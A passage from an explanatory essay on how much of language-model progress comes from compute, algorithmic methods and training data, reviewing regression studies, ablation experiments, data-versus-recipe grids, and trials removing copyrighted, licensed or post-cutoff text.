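Mertens and colleagues report only the first multiplier, but their coefficients give the other three by the same formula. The spread is a reason to treat 7.5 with caution. The multipliers of 2.2 and 1.7 are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The 51 is large mainly because compute seems to matter so little among the larger models, which could be an artefact of measurement error. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish their compute, so Mertens and colleagues used one website's estimates, and errors in a measurement usually make its effect look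 weaker. The timing is also odd, because in the full sample the whole gain falls between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third.

### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effects "secret sauce" and express them as multipliers relative to small developers. The multiplier is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. OpenAI's coefficient would give a multiplier of about 10, but for both OpenAI and Anthropic the standard error is nearly as large as the coefficient. The evidence for secret advantages is therefore weakest for the companies that people most often suspect of having them.

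The word "secret" may mislead. The effect includes everything that makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute and date, and Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, fine-tuning, teacher models and engineering among the likely causes. Some of these are the company's own work, but a dataset might consist of answers that the company paid thousands of people to write, or of public text that it filtered well. The regression can't distinguish these cases.

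Teacher models cause a further problem because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student. The Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. In a regression, this would appear as a 30-fold gain in efficiency, even though much of the work was done earlier, perhaps at another company.

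Differences within companies are nearly as large as those between them. Among models from the main developers, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date. With the same compute, a model at the 10th percentile would score about 30% and one at the 90th about 60%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the efficiency gap is 186-fold. Some of this variation probably comes from specialization, since a model tuned for one task may do badly at another, and some from errors in the compute figures. Mertens and colleagues also mention experimentation, which would mean that even a skilled developer cannot be sure in advance how a model will turn out.

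### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They compare the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and find that compute's share rises from 77% to 88%. A share of a single model's score is hard to interpret because it depends on where one starts counting compute, and a logarithm has no natural zero. The difference between the two models does not depend on the starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer +0.3 and the model-specific remainder −1.3, so GPT-4.5 did worse than one would expect from an OpenAI model of its date and size.

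Two features of this comparison favour compute. The first is the estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. In an online discussion of a different estimate, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant gave an informal figure of roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth as much. With the same slope, that figure would cut compute's contribution from 2.9 to 1.9. The second is that GPT-4 does not appear as the leader of the first period, although OpenAI released it in March 2023 and it was stronger than Llama 2 70B.

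When Mertens and colleagues left out the models with estimated compute, the last leader became DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. Its score was about 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's, and compute contributed 1.5 of that. The conclusion that compute dominated at the top in these years therefore holds up reasonably well, though the exact percentage changes.

The results are very different for models of modest ability. Early in the sample, the smallest model from a main developer to pass 15% on the test was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed 15% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Shared progress contributed 0.7 orders of magnitude to this reduction and developer effects contributed 0.8, about half each. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

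### Why shared progress explains so little

In the same regression, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 but explains at most a tenth of the differences between models. These results are consistent because compute varied far more, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed large and small models separately, which narrows the range of compute, the share explained by shared progress rose.

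Even the 7.5 leaves out whatever all the models have in common, for the reason Lewontin gave about genes that everyone carries. The 2012–2023 data contain 103 transformers and 127 models of other kinds, so Ho and colleagues could estimate that using the transformer architecture was equivalent to having about 7.2 times the compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. But nearly all of the 809 newer models are transformers, so the constant β₀ absorbs the architecture's effect, along with that of the public web.

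"Shared" also has a narrow meaning in this regression. It refers to the average improvement between one period and another, so a trick that every company discovered separately and kept secret would count as shared. A published method that one company adopted a year before its rivals would count partly as that company's advantage.

Mertens and colleagues count some shared resources as compute. They calculate compute from parameters and tokens, so when a developer trains the same model on twice as much public text, the compute doubles and they attribute the benefit of the extra text to scale.

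Developers also share whole models. Most of the 809 entries come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The 770 models there derive from only 211 base models, so at least 559 are adaptations. Mertens and colleagues generally gave an adapted model the token count of its base model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes one of Meta's models thus enters the regression with compute that Meta paid for. The comparison measures what the hobbyist added relative to that compute, not how much the hobbyist relied on Meta. The 32% figure for compute is therefore a poor guide to how much of these models' ability their own developers bought.

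### Newer estimates

More recent estimates disagree on how fast efficiency is improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models instead of training them. It uses the prices of open-weight models, which reflect competition less than those of proprietary models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the fall in these prices implies an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

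The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. This measures catching up with an ability that has already been demonstrated, which is probably easier than reaching it first, because the later developer can learn from the earlier model's outputs. The rates for individual levels range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, which a critic in the online discussion took as a sign that the method is unreliable. Overall, the author expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

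Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. He focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model because he wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
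| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Cost of running open-weight models | About 3-fold |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four pooled estimates | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

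The estimates agree that efficiency improves severalfold a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Anson Ho worked on three of them, MIRI relied on Epoch AI's compute figures, and Tadepalli took his inputs from earlier literature. The estimates also measure different things, so a developer could improve 3-fold a year by one measure and 20-fold by another.

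None of these comparisons deals well with post-training, for which developers publish very little compute data. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not include the compute such models use while answering. Adding the ten back did not change the Shapley shares, but progress at the frontier then appeared to depend less on scale. Their sample also ends just before this kind of training spread through the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released later in 2025, than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of normal progress at the frontier.

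## Training experiments that change data and method separately

Developers rarely release an old design trained on a new corpus, so comparisons of released models can't show how well GPT-2 would have done with the web corpora of 2025. An experimenter can train that model. Swapping one part for another while holding the rest fixed directly measures how much worse the model does, without assumptions about how laboratories chose their compute. However, few people outside the large companies can afford to train anything but very small models.

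### Reverting one method at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT and Olin College, looks for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, roughly nine thousand times smaller than the larger Olmo 3. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

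| Part | Older version | Newer version | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step inside a layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | RoPE | 1.44 |
| Place of normalization, which keeps values inside the model in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Formula for normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |
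| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these even doubles efficiency. Papers that introduce a method also tend to report larger gains from it than later papers do, and larger than these experiments found.

Gundlach and colleagues then put the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule into one model, which made it close to the original 2017 transformer. Multiplying the gains from each change implies that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading language architecture before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times implied by multiplying the separate gains.

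They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test would exaggerate what the modern engine contributes. The contributions of data, code and compute were exaggerated in the same way in the imaginary system that scored 90, where the losses from removing each one separately added up to 270. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the separate gains here add up to about one and a half times the combined gain.

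The two comparisons show essentially one shortfall, because the prediction of 21.7 includes the same four parts as the prediction of 3.55. The size of that shortfall depends on how the gain is measured. Curves fitted to many runs give a gain of 1.33 from the four parts, whereas individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. Adding up ablations probably does overstate what the parts achieve together, but this experiment does not establish by how much.

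### Gains that grow with compute

A 7.9-fold gain is tiny next to 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by a property that the usual estimates assume away, namely that some methods help large models more than small ones. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same public web corpus, C4. To each architecture they fitted

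L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where L is the prediction error, C is compute and 1.9 is the error that they assumed no model could remove. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For the two to reach the same error, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase for the transformer therefore requires a 24-fold increase for the LSTM, and the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. The older transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve runs almost parallel to the modern one.

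A second change also matters more at scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this with the Chinchilla rule, which increases both about equally. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the benefit instead of training models. They found that the two rules perform about the same at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that the newer one has a multiplier of about 3.4 at 10²² FLOP. Their calculation uses the formula's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later disputed.

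Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. This total includes two factors that do not vary with scale. The four parts contribute 1.33, and mixture-of-experts models, which divide their layers into many small networks and run only a few for each token, contribute a doubling taken from the literature. Dividing 3,360 by both factors leaves about 1,260 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain to these two changes because the logarithm of 1,260 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360.

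These results rest on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia chips of a model introduced in 2017. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the first version of the study used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to draw conclusions about models at 10²³, which he calls "heroically extrapolating". That version estimated a 6,930-fold gain for 2012–2023, twice the revised figure.

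Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes. Keeping the fitted errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Tuning could easily cause an error of that kind, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Removing one unsuitable standard setting cut a small LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings exist for larger LSTMs, their curve may be steeper than the fitted one. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every variant tested, so that conclusion is more robust than the estimated total of 3,360.

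### Few ideas and a lot of compute

If the reconstruction is roughly right, most of the efficiency gain came from two published ideas, which are as valuable as they now are because other people spent money on compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, gives an example based on the first version of the study. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A regression on release dates would attribute the difference to steady invention.

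The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with identical methods and increasing compute. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers doesn't grow.

Even if the transformer brought a large gain, AI would not necessarily have stalled without the particular people who invented it. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, so someone would have noticed the advantage. If so, removing the inventors would only have delayed progress, though removing the idea itself would have caused an enormous loss. Nobody can test this by experiment, but the argument is plausible for any method whose advantage grows with scale, since more compute makes the advantage easier to spot.

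The same essay suggests that the list of such methods is too short. One later study of mixture-of-experts models estimated their advantage at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and another estimated it at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the advantage was still growing. The two estimates are inconsistent, but both are well above the twofold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

### Crossing recipes with corpora

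All these models trained on C4, so the experiments could not detect a gain from better data. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and college student Jerry Han varied both data and method, and their results came out in September 2026. Patel had described the plan in *Ryan Greenblatt* (Patel and Greenblatt, 2026), an interview with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier selected from a crawl of the whole web. The seven recipes and seven corpora give 49 combinations.

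They trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the number of parameters, and with it the number of tokens, to find the split with the lowest error on unseen text from the same corpus. They kept the tokenizer and maximum text length the same throughout. They then gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. To get a compute multiplier, they found the smallest budget at which the newer version matched the older version's score at a given budget.

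At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest corpus had a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because multipliers compound, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, which shows that data contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes.

Part of the gain can come from either better data or a better recipe. When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains, 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes, multiply to 44-fold. They therefore overlap considerably, as the gains in the single ablations did, unless noise in the scores has distorted one of the figures. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, the Shapley shares of the joint gain in logarithms are about 72% for data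 and 28% for recipes.

Patel and Han themselves conclude that data and recipes act mostly independently. They fitted

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus

to the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and this explained 88% of the variance. (The 88% in the other study is a share of a logarithmic gain and has nothing to do with this one.) The fit is encouraging, since Lewontin allowed that an analysis of variance can recover how causes work if their effects add up. But it describes test scores at one budget, and there was only one training run per combination at that budget. With a single run, nobody can separate an interaction between recipe and corpus from the luck of that run. A good additive fit is also compatible with a sizeable overlap at the corner of the grid where both parts are newest.

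### What small models and easy tests leave out

The choice of tests affects how corpora rank. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including medical papers, program code, court opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think these specialist texts do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or law might reverse the order. The people who wrote the specialist texts could therefore appear to have made a negative contribution only because the tests didn't cover their subjects.

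Experiments on small models may exaggerate the value of filtering. A small model can absorb only a limited amount of text, so it benefits when low-quality text is removed. A large model can absorb more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Other evidence suggests that better corpora still help well above 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite the DCLM team's claim of a 10-fold gain from its own corpus in trials at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, though most common web corpora in those trials were within a factor of three of one another. These budgets are still far below those of current commercial models.

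The small scale of the experiments probably affects the result for recipes more than the result for data. Much work on methods aims to keep large training runs from failing or to spread them over thousands of chips, and a model that trains easily on a few chips gains nothing from it. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, has a multiplier of 1 in their measure because it saves time and energy but does not reduce the number of operations (FLOP). The multiplier of 3.7 for recipes is best read as a figure for small models, and the true contribution at the frontier could be much higher.

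Patel and Han's corpora cover only part of what "data" now means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) distinguishes material that companies pay experts to write, material that other models produce, and the filtering of existing text. Patel and Han tested mainly the filtering, since most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl. Their figure of 12.0 therefore doesn't measure what a company gains by paying experts.

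*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also contains a rough check. Nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about one six-hundredth of the cost. The essay attributes 6-fold of this reduction to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to learning methods, 2.5-fold to engineering and 8-fold to data. An 8-fold gain from data would be close to Patel and Han's result, but it is a guess by someone who says they have no experience training language models. The four factors multiply to 600, but so would many other combinations, so the total doesn't confirm the estimate for data.

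### Why the results seem to disagree

The two studies varied different things, so their findings conflict much less than they seem to. One attributes most progress to a change of architecture, and the other finds that data mattered more than the whole recipe.

| | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Corpus | C4 throughout | Seven corpora |
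| Oldest architecture | LSTM | GPT-2, a transformer |
| Division of compute between parameters and text | Kaplan's rule, then Chinchilla's | The best division for every combination |
| Measure | Prediction error | Scores on ten tests |
| Largest training runs | At most 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Patel and Han's design excludes both changes that make up 88% of the gain in the reconstruction. Their oldest recipe is already a transformer, and they looked for the best division of compute in every case, which gave GPT-2's recipe the benefit of the Chinchilla correction three years early. Their comparison of recipes therefore measures only the smaller improvements to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues put those at 1.33-fold or 2.7-fold, depending on the measurement, and Patel and Han put a somewhat different set at 3.7-fold. Where the studies overlap, both show that these improvements were modest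 at small scale.

The measures also favour different inputs. Prediction error is a good way to compare two architectures on one corpus, but it can't rank corpora fairly. A corpus full of repetitive advertisements is easy to predict, so a model trained on it could have a very low error on similar text without having learned much. Patel and Han therefore had to use tests. Test scores favour corpora that resemble the questions, while error on C4 favours models that predict all of C4 well, including its spam.

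This is also why the gain that the reconstruction leaves unexplained should not be treated as the contribution of data. The first version left a gap of about 3-fold between its total and the 22,000. Alex Fogelson, who co-wrote the study, rejected the inference that better data produced at most a 3-fold gain in eleven years. He wrote in an online discussion that the study does not claim that data fills the gap or try to explain improvements in capability more broadly. The 22,000 also comes from prediction error on fixed texts, so better data could raise test scores a lot and leave it almost unchanged.

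Data may therefore account for most of the improvement users have noticed since 2019, even if the transformer accounts for most of the fall in prediction error since 2012. It is equally possible that methods matter most at the frontier, where neither study trained any models. Ho thinks both matter. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he points out that tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. He also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than methods that need more compute to be useful.

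### Whether better filtering counts as data

Even if the 12-fold gain held for every model, people would still disagree about whom to credit. Ho considers Beren Millidge's argument, which Epoch AI's newsletter summarizes, the best one for the importance of data. Developers have moved from nearly raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay companies such as Surge AI large sums for training material. Millidge wants a separate term for data because "algorithmic progress" makes people imagine clever new learning methods, when the main change was in the training data.

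Millidge's most concrete example is a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with Meta's Llama 2. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen 3 is far better. This suggests that better data made the difference, but Qwen 3 also had a larger corpus, so the comparison doesn't separate quality from quantity. Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, and said he would bet that the data mattered more. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind, and the data did matter more at their scale.

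Ryan Greenblatt accepts that corpora have improved but disputes that human contributors supplied the improvement. In the interview with Patel, he says the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later web corpus, is "better described as an algorithmic improvement". Researchers made this improvement by training small models on different selections of pages and keeping the selections that worked. This requires computing power and time but no newly written expert material. Greenblatt acknowledges that more people now post on the web, so there is more to collect, but he expects this to matter much less than better collection and filtering.

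Millidge's and Greenblatt's classifications can both be correct about the same 12-fold gain because they address different questions, which are easily confused when dividing credit. Millidge's concerns what the model's ability depends on. A model trained on the old corpus is worse, so the ability depends on the new one. Greenblatt's concerns how the new corpus came to be better than the old one. If a developer filters the same pages more cleverly, the ability still depends entirely on those pages and their authors, but the improvement comes from the developer or from whoever published the filter.

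Filtering by machine still depends on people. OpenWebText used Reddit users' votes to decide which pages to keep. Later corpora replaced those votes with trained classifiers, but a classifier has to learn from examples of good text. The classifier used for Olmo 3 was trained on chatbot conversations and answered questions, some of which people wrote. Curation thus draws on human judgement that a count of new documents would miss, and that judgement comes from different people than those who wrote the pages.

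The two men disagree about how much paid experts matter in post-training. Patel thinks that improving GPT-3.5's programming without them would have been very difficult. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems would be almost as good at AI research even without the last two doublings in the amount of expert data. He thinks developers now build better practice tasks mainly because they know which tasks to build and have models to help. He also says that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replies that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that spending on an input doesn't measure how much would be lost without it, but this doesn't show that expert data resembles oil, and neither man had a measurement of that loss.

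### Separating new writing from better curation

In the grid, a newer corpus differs from an older one in both the pages available and the method used to select them. Common Crawl keeps dated snapshots, so an experimenter could separate the two effects by applying both curation methods to both crawls, then training one model recipe on each of the four resulting corpora.

| | Pages crawled by 2019 | Pages crawled by 2025 |
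|---|---|---|
| Curation methods of 2019 | Old pages, old selection | New pages, old selection |
| Curation methods of 2025 | Old pages, new selection | New pages, new selection |

Suppose the resulting models scored 30 and 33 in the upper row and 41 and 45 in the lower. Better curation would add 11 or 12 points, and newer pages 3 or 4. Greenblatt would be right about the source of the improvement, although all the models would still depend on people's writing. If the columns differed more than the rows, the growth and change of the web would explain more of the improvement.

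A larger crawl lets a developer select pages more strictly, so the experimenter should run one version with equal numbers of raw pages from each crawl and another with all of them. The first tests whether newer writing is more useful page for page, while the second includes the benefit of having more pages to choose from. The experimenter should train the 2025 classifier only on examples that existed in 2019, or newer human judgement will affect which of the old pages are kept. The newer crawl also contains text written by chatbots, and the experimenter would have to identify it, or at least estimate how much there is, before crediting the difference in results to people.

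Measuring the value of commissioned expert writing would require a different comparison. Three training runs could use the same curation and compute, with the same small part of the corpus replaced in each. The first would use new explanations by specialists, the second the best remaining web pages, and the third model-written explanations. The differences in score would measure how much is lost by substituting web pages or model-written text for the specialists' work. The tests would have to cover the specialists' subjects, or their work could score as poorly as the Pile did.

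Greenblatt proposes a similar experiment for post-training. In one version, Anthropic's Mythos 5 would build a training process using current methods, material from the internet and very little help from experts. In the other, it would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. He expects the first version to do quite well. But the versions differ in both methods and expert data, so comparing them would not separate the effects of the two. That would also require testing current methods with a great deal of expert data and 2024 methods with very little.

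Even then, Mythos 5 would be a poor stand-in for a developer without expert data. If experts' work helped train it, as Patel's account of the industry implies, their knowledge could shape every exercise it writes and every grade it gives. The version with few experts would then still depend on those earlier experts, and the experiment would measure only how much additional experts add.

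## Experiments that remove, trace or replace human-made data

Patel and Han's corpora differed mainly in how their web pages were selected, so their experiment could not show how much a model gains from any particular group of writers. One way to find out is to train a model without that group's work. Researchers have also traced models' answers to individual documents, and have tried to replace human examples with ones generated by programs.

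### Leaving out text without an open licence

Most text on the web is under copyright, and few of its authors agreed to its use in training. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested how well a model performs when trained without unlicensed text. They collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, program code, court opinions, patents, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. All of it is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They left out text written by language models, because those models had been trained on unlicensed text.

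After filtering, the researchers trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The open corpus averaged 40.8 on a set of multiple-choice tests, compared with 39.6 for the Pile and 43.7 for FineWeb, the best of the unlicensed corpora. The gap of about three points with FineWeb varied widely across the tests.

| Test | Open corpus | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
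| MMLU, academic knowledge | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| ARC, school science | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, general knowledge | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag, how an everyday scene continues | 39.9 | 48.2 |

HellaSwag and PIQA account for over 70% of the difference. Kandpal and colleagues note that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which are rare in the open corpus. Removing unlicensed text therefore seems to hurt a model mostly by removing what ordinary people write about their daily lives. Both models score close to 25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so that test is little use for comparing them at this scale.

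They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on eleven tests, while five models of the same size that other teams had trained on a trillion tokens of unlicensed text averaged 48.6 to 54.5. The open model did much better on the two programming tests, but on the other nine it averaged 58.9, about a point below four of the five. The models also differ in more than their data, and the open one probably benefited from newer curation methods, so the near tie doesn't show that unlicensed text adds nothing.

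The quantity of openly licensed text may be a bigger problem than its quality. To reach a trillion training tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat many of their sources six times, and for a version trained on two trillion, they used some of them 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3. Much of its lead over their models presumably comes from the additional training, which openly licensed text could support only with far more repetition.

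Later work suggests that a corpus's licence matters less than its contents. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, about ten times as many as in the small trials above. Models trained on MixtureVitae, a permissively licensed corpus, nearly matched the average score of those trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the web. They caught up almost entirely through MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where scores are sensitive to training text that resembles instructions. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu models led by 0.64 to 0.59.

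Removing only the sites that object to crawling seems to reduce capability less. Many sites use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found no significant loss from obeying these files at model sizes a university can afford, but it did not test larger models and warned that the gap could grow as more sites opt out. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers applied such refusals retroactively to pages already collected. English lost more tokens than the other languages did.

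In a pre-registered comparison in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 1,431 permissively licensed articles instead of all 2,657 lowered its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 2.1). The effect of the licence is hard to isolate because the permissively licensed set was also little more than half the size, so the loss could come from having fewer articles of any kind.

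In nearly all these trials, other people's writing replaced whatever was removed. Kandpal's team lost three points by replacing bloggers' writing with that of scientists, programmers and Wikipedia editors. The loss would be far larger without writing from any of these groups.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation in 2023, and the Ministry of Culture had the National Library measure how their material affected the performance of language models. The library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*). The base corpus had 40 billion words and no publisher-controlled books or newspapers. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including 27 billion from those books and newspapers.

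The team trained models from scratch on the base and extended corpora for the same number of steps. Their total scores across nine skills, such as translation and reading comprehension, were 414.0 and 441.8 respectively, a gain of 6.7%. This gain can't be attributed to the publishers' material alone, because about 15 billion of the additional words came from other sources, such as web pages, code and Wikipedia, which the team added to keep the proportions of the languages constant.

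The gain almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, with the two versions scoring 480.3 and 483.0. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest either that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more hardly helped, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar books and articles. The first explanation would mean that the publishers' material contributed little, while the second would mean that this comparison can't show how much it contributed.

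To compare kinds of writing, the team continued training the base-corpus model on one kind at a time. Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4% and nonfiction books raised it by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4% and translated books by 1.1%. The team did not train a control model for the same extra time on more of the base corpus, so some of the gains may come from the additional training.

Fiction improved the score for varied and readable writing by 7.8%, and none of the tests required a model to write a story or follow a plot, so the results don't show that fiction makes models worse overall. De la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that could detect what fiction contributes.

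Research assistants wrote nearly 5,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuning on these raised the base model's score from 414.0 to 445.4. This is slightly more than the gain from the whole extended corpus, which contains much more text. The same instructions raised the extended model's score by only 16.5 points, so the two gains partly overlap. The instructions probably had such a large effect for their size because they taught the models to use and present knowledge they already had from pretraining, without which 5,000 examples would have achieved almost nothing.

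After seeing the experiment's results, some newspapers objected to the release of the base models. The team removed about a billion words from the training data and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. One would expect this when one group of publishers withdraws but many others supply similar text.

*Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models that continued their training without Books3, a collection of copyrighted English books since taken offline, were worse at predicting the text of scientific papers, old books and mathematical writing. The paper attributes this to professional writers producing well-structured text with few errors.

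### Leaving out everything after a certain date

A more drastic experiment removes everything written after a chosen year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model trained only on historical text. According to the project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The team also trained a second model on modern text with the same architecture and training compute, so differences between the two should come from the text.

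Comparing how well a historical model predicts text from before and after its cutoff is less informative. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures prediction error in bits per byte of text. For talkie, the error rises by 41%, from 1.14 on text from before its cutoff to 1.61 on later text. For Llama 3.1 8B it rises by 42%, even though Llama's cutoff is 2023, so the increase can't be a measure of the decades missing from talkie's training data.

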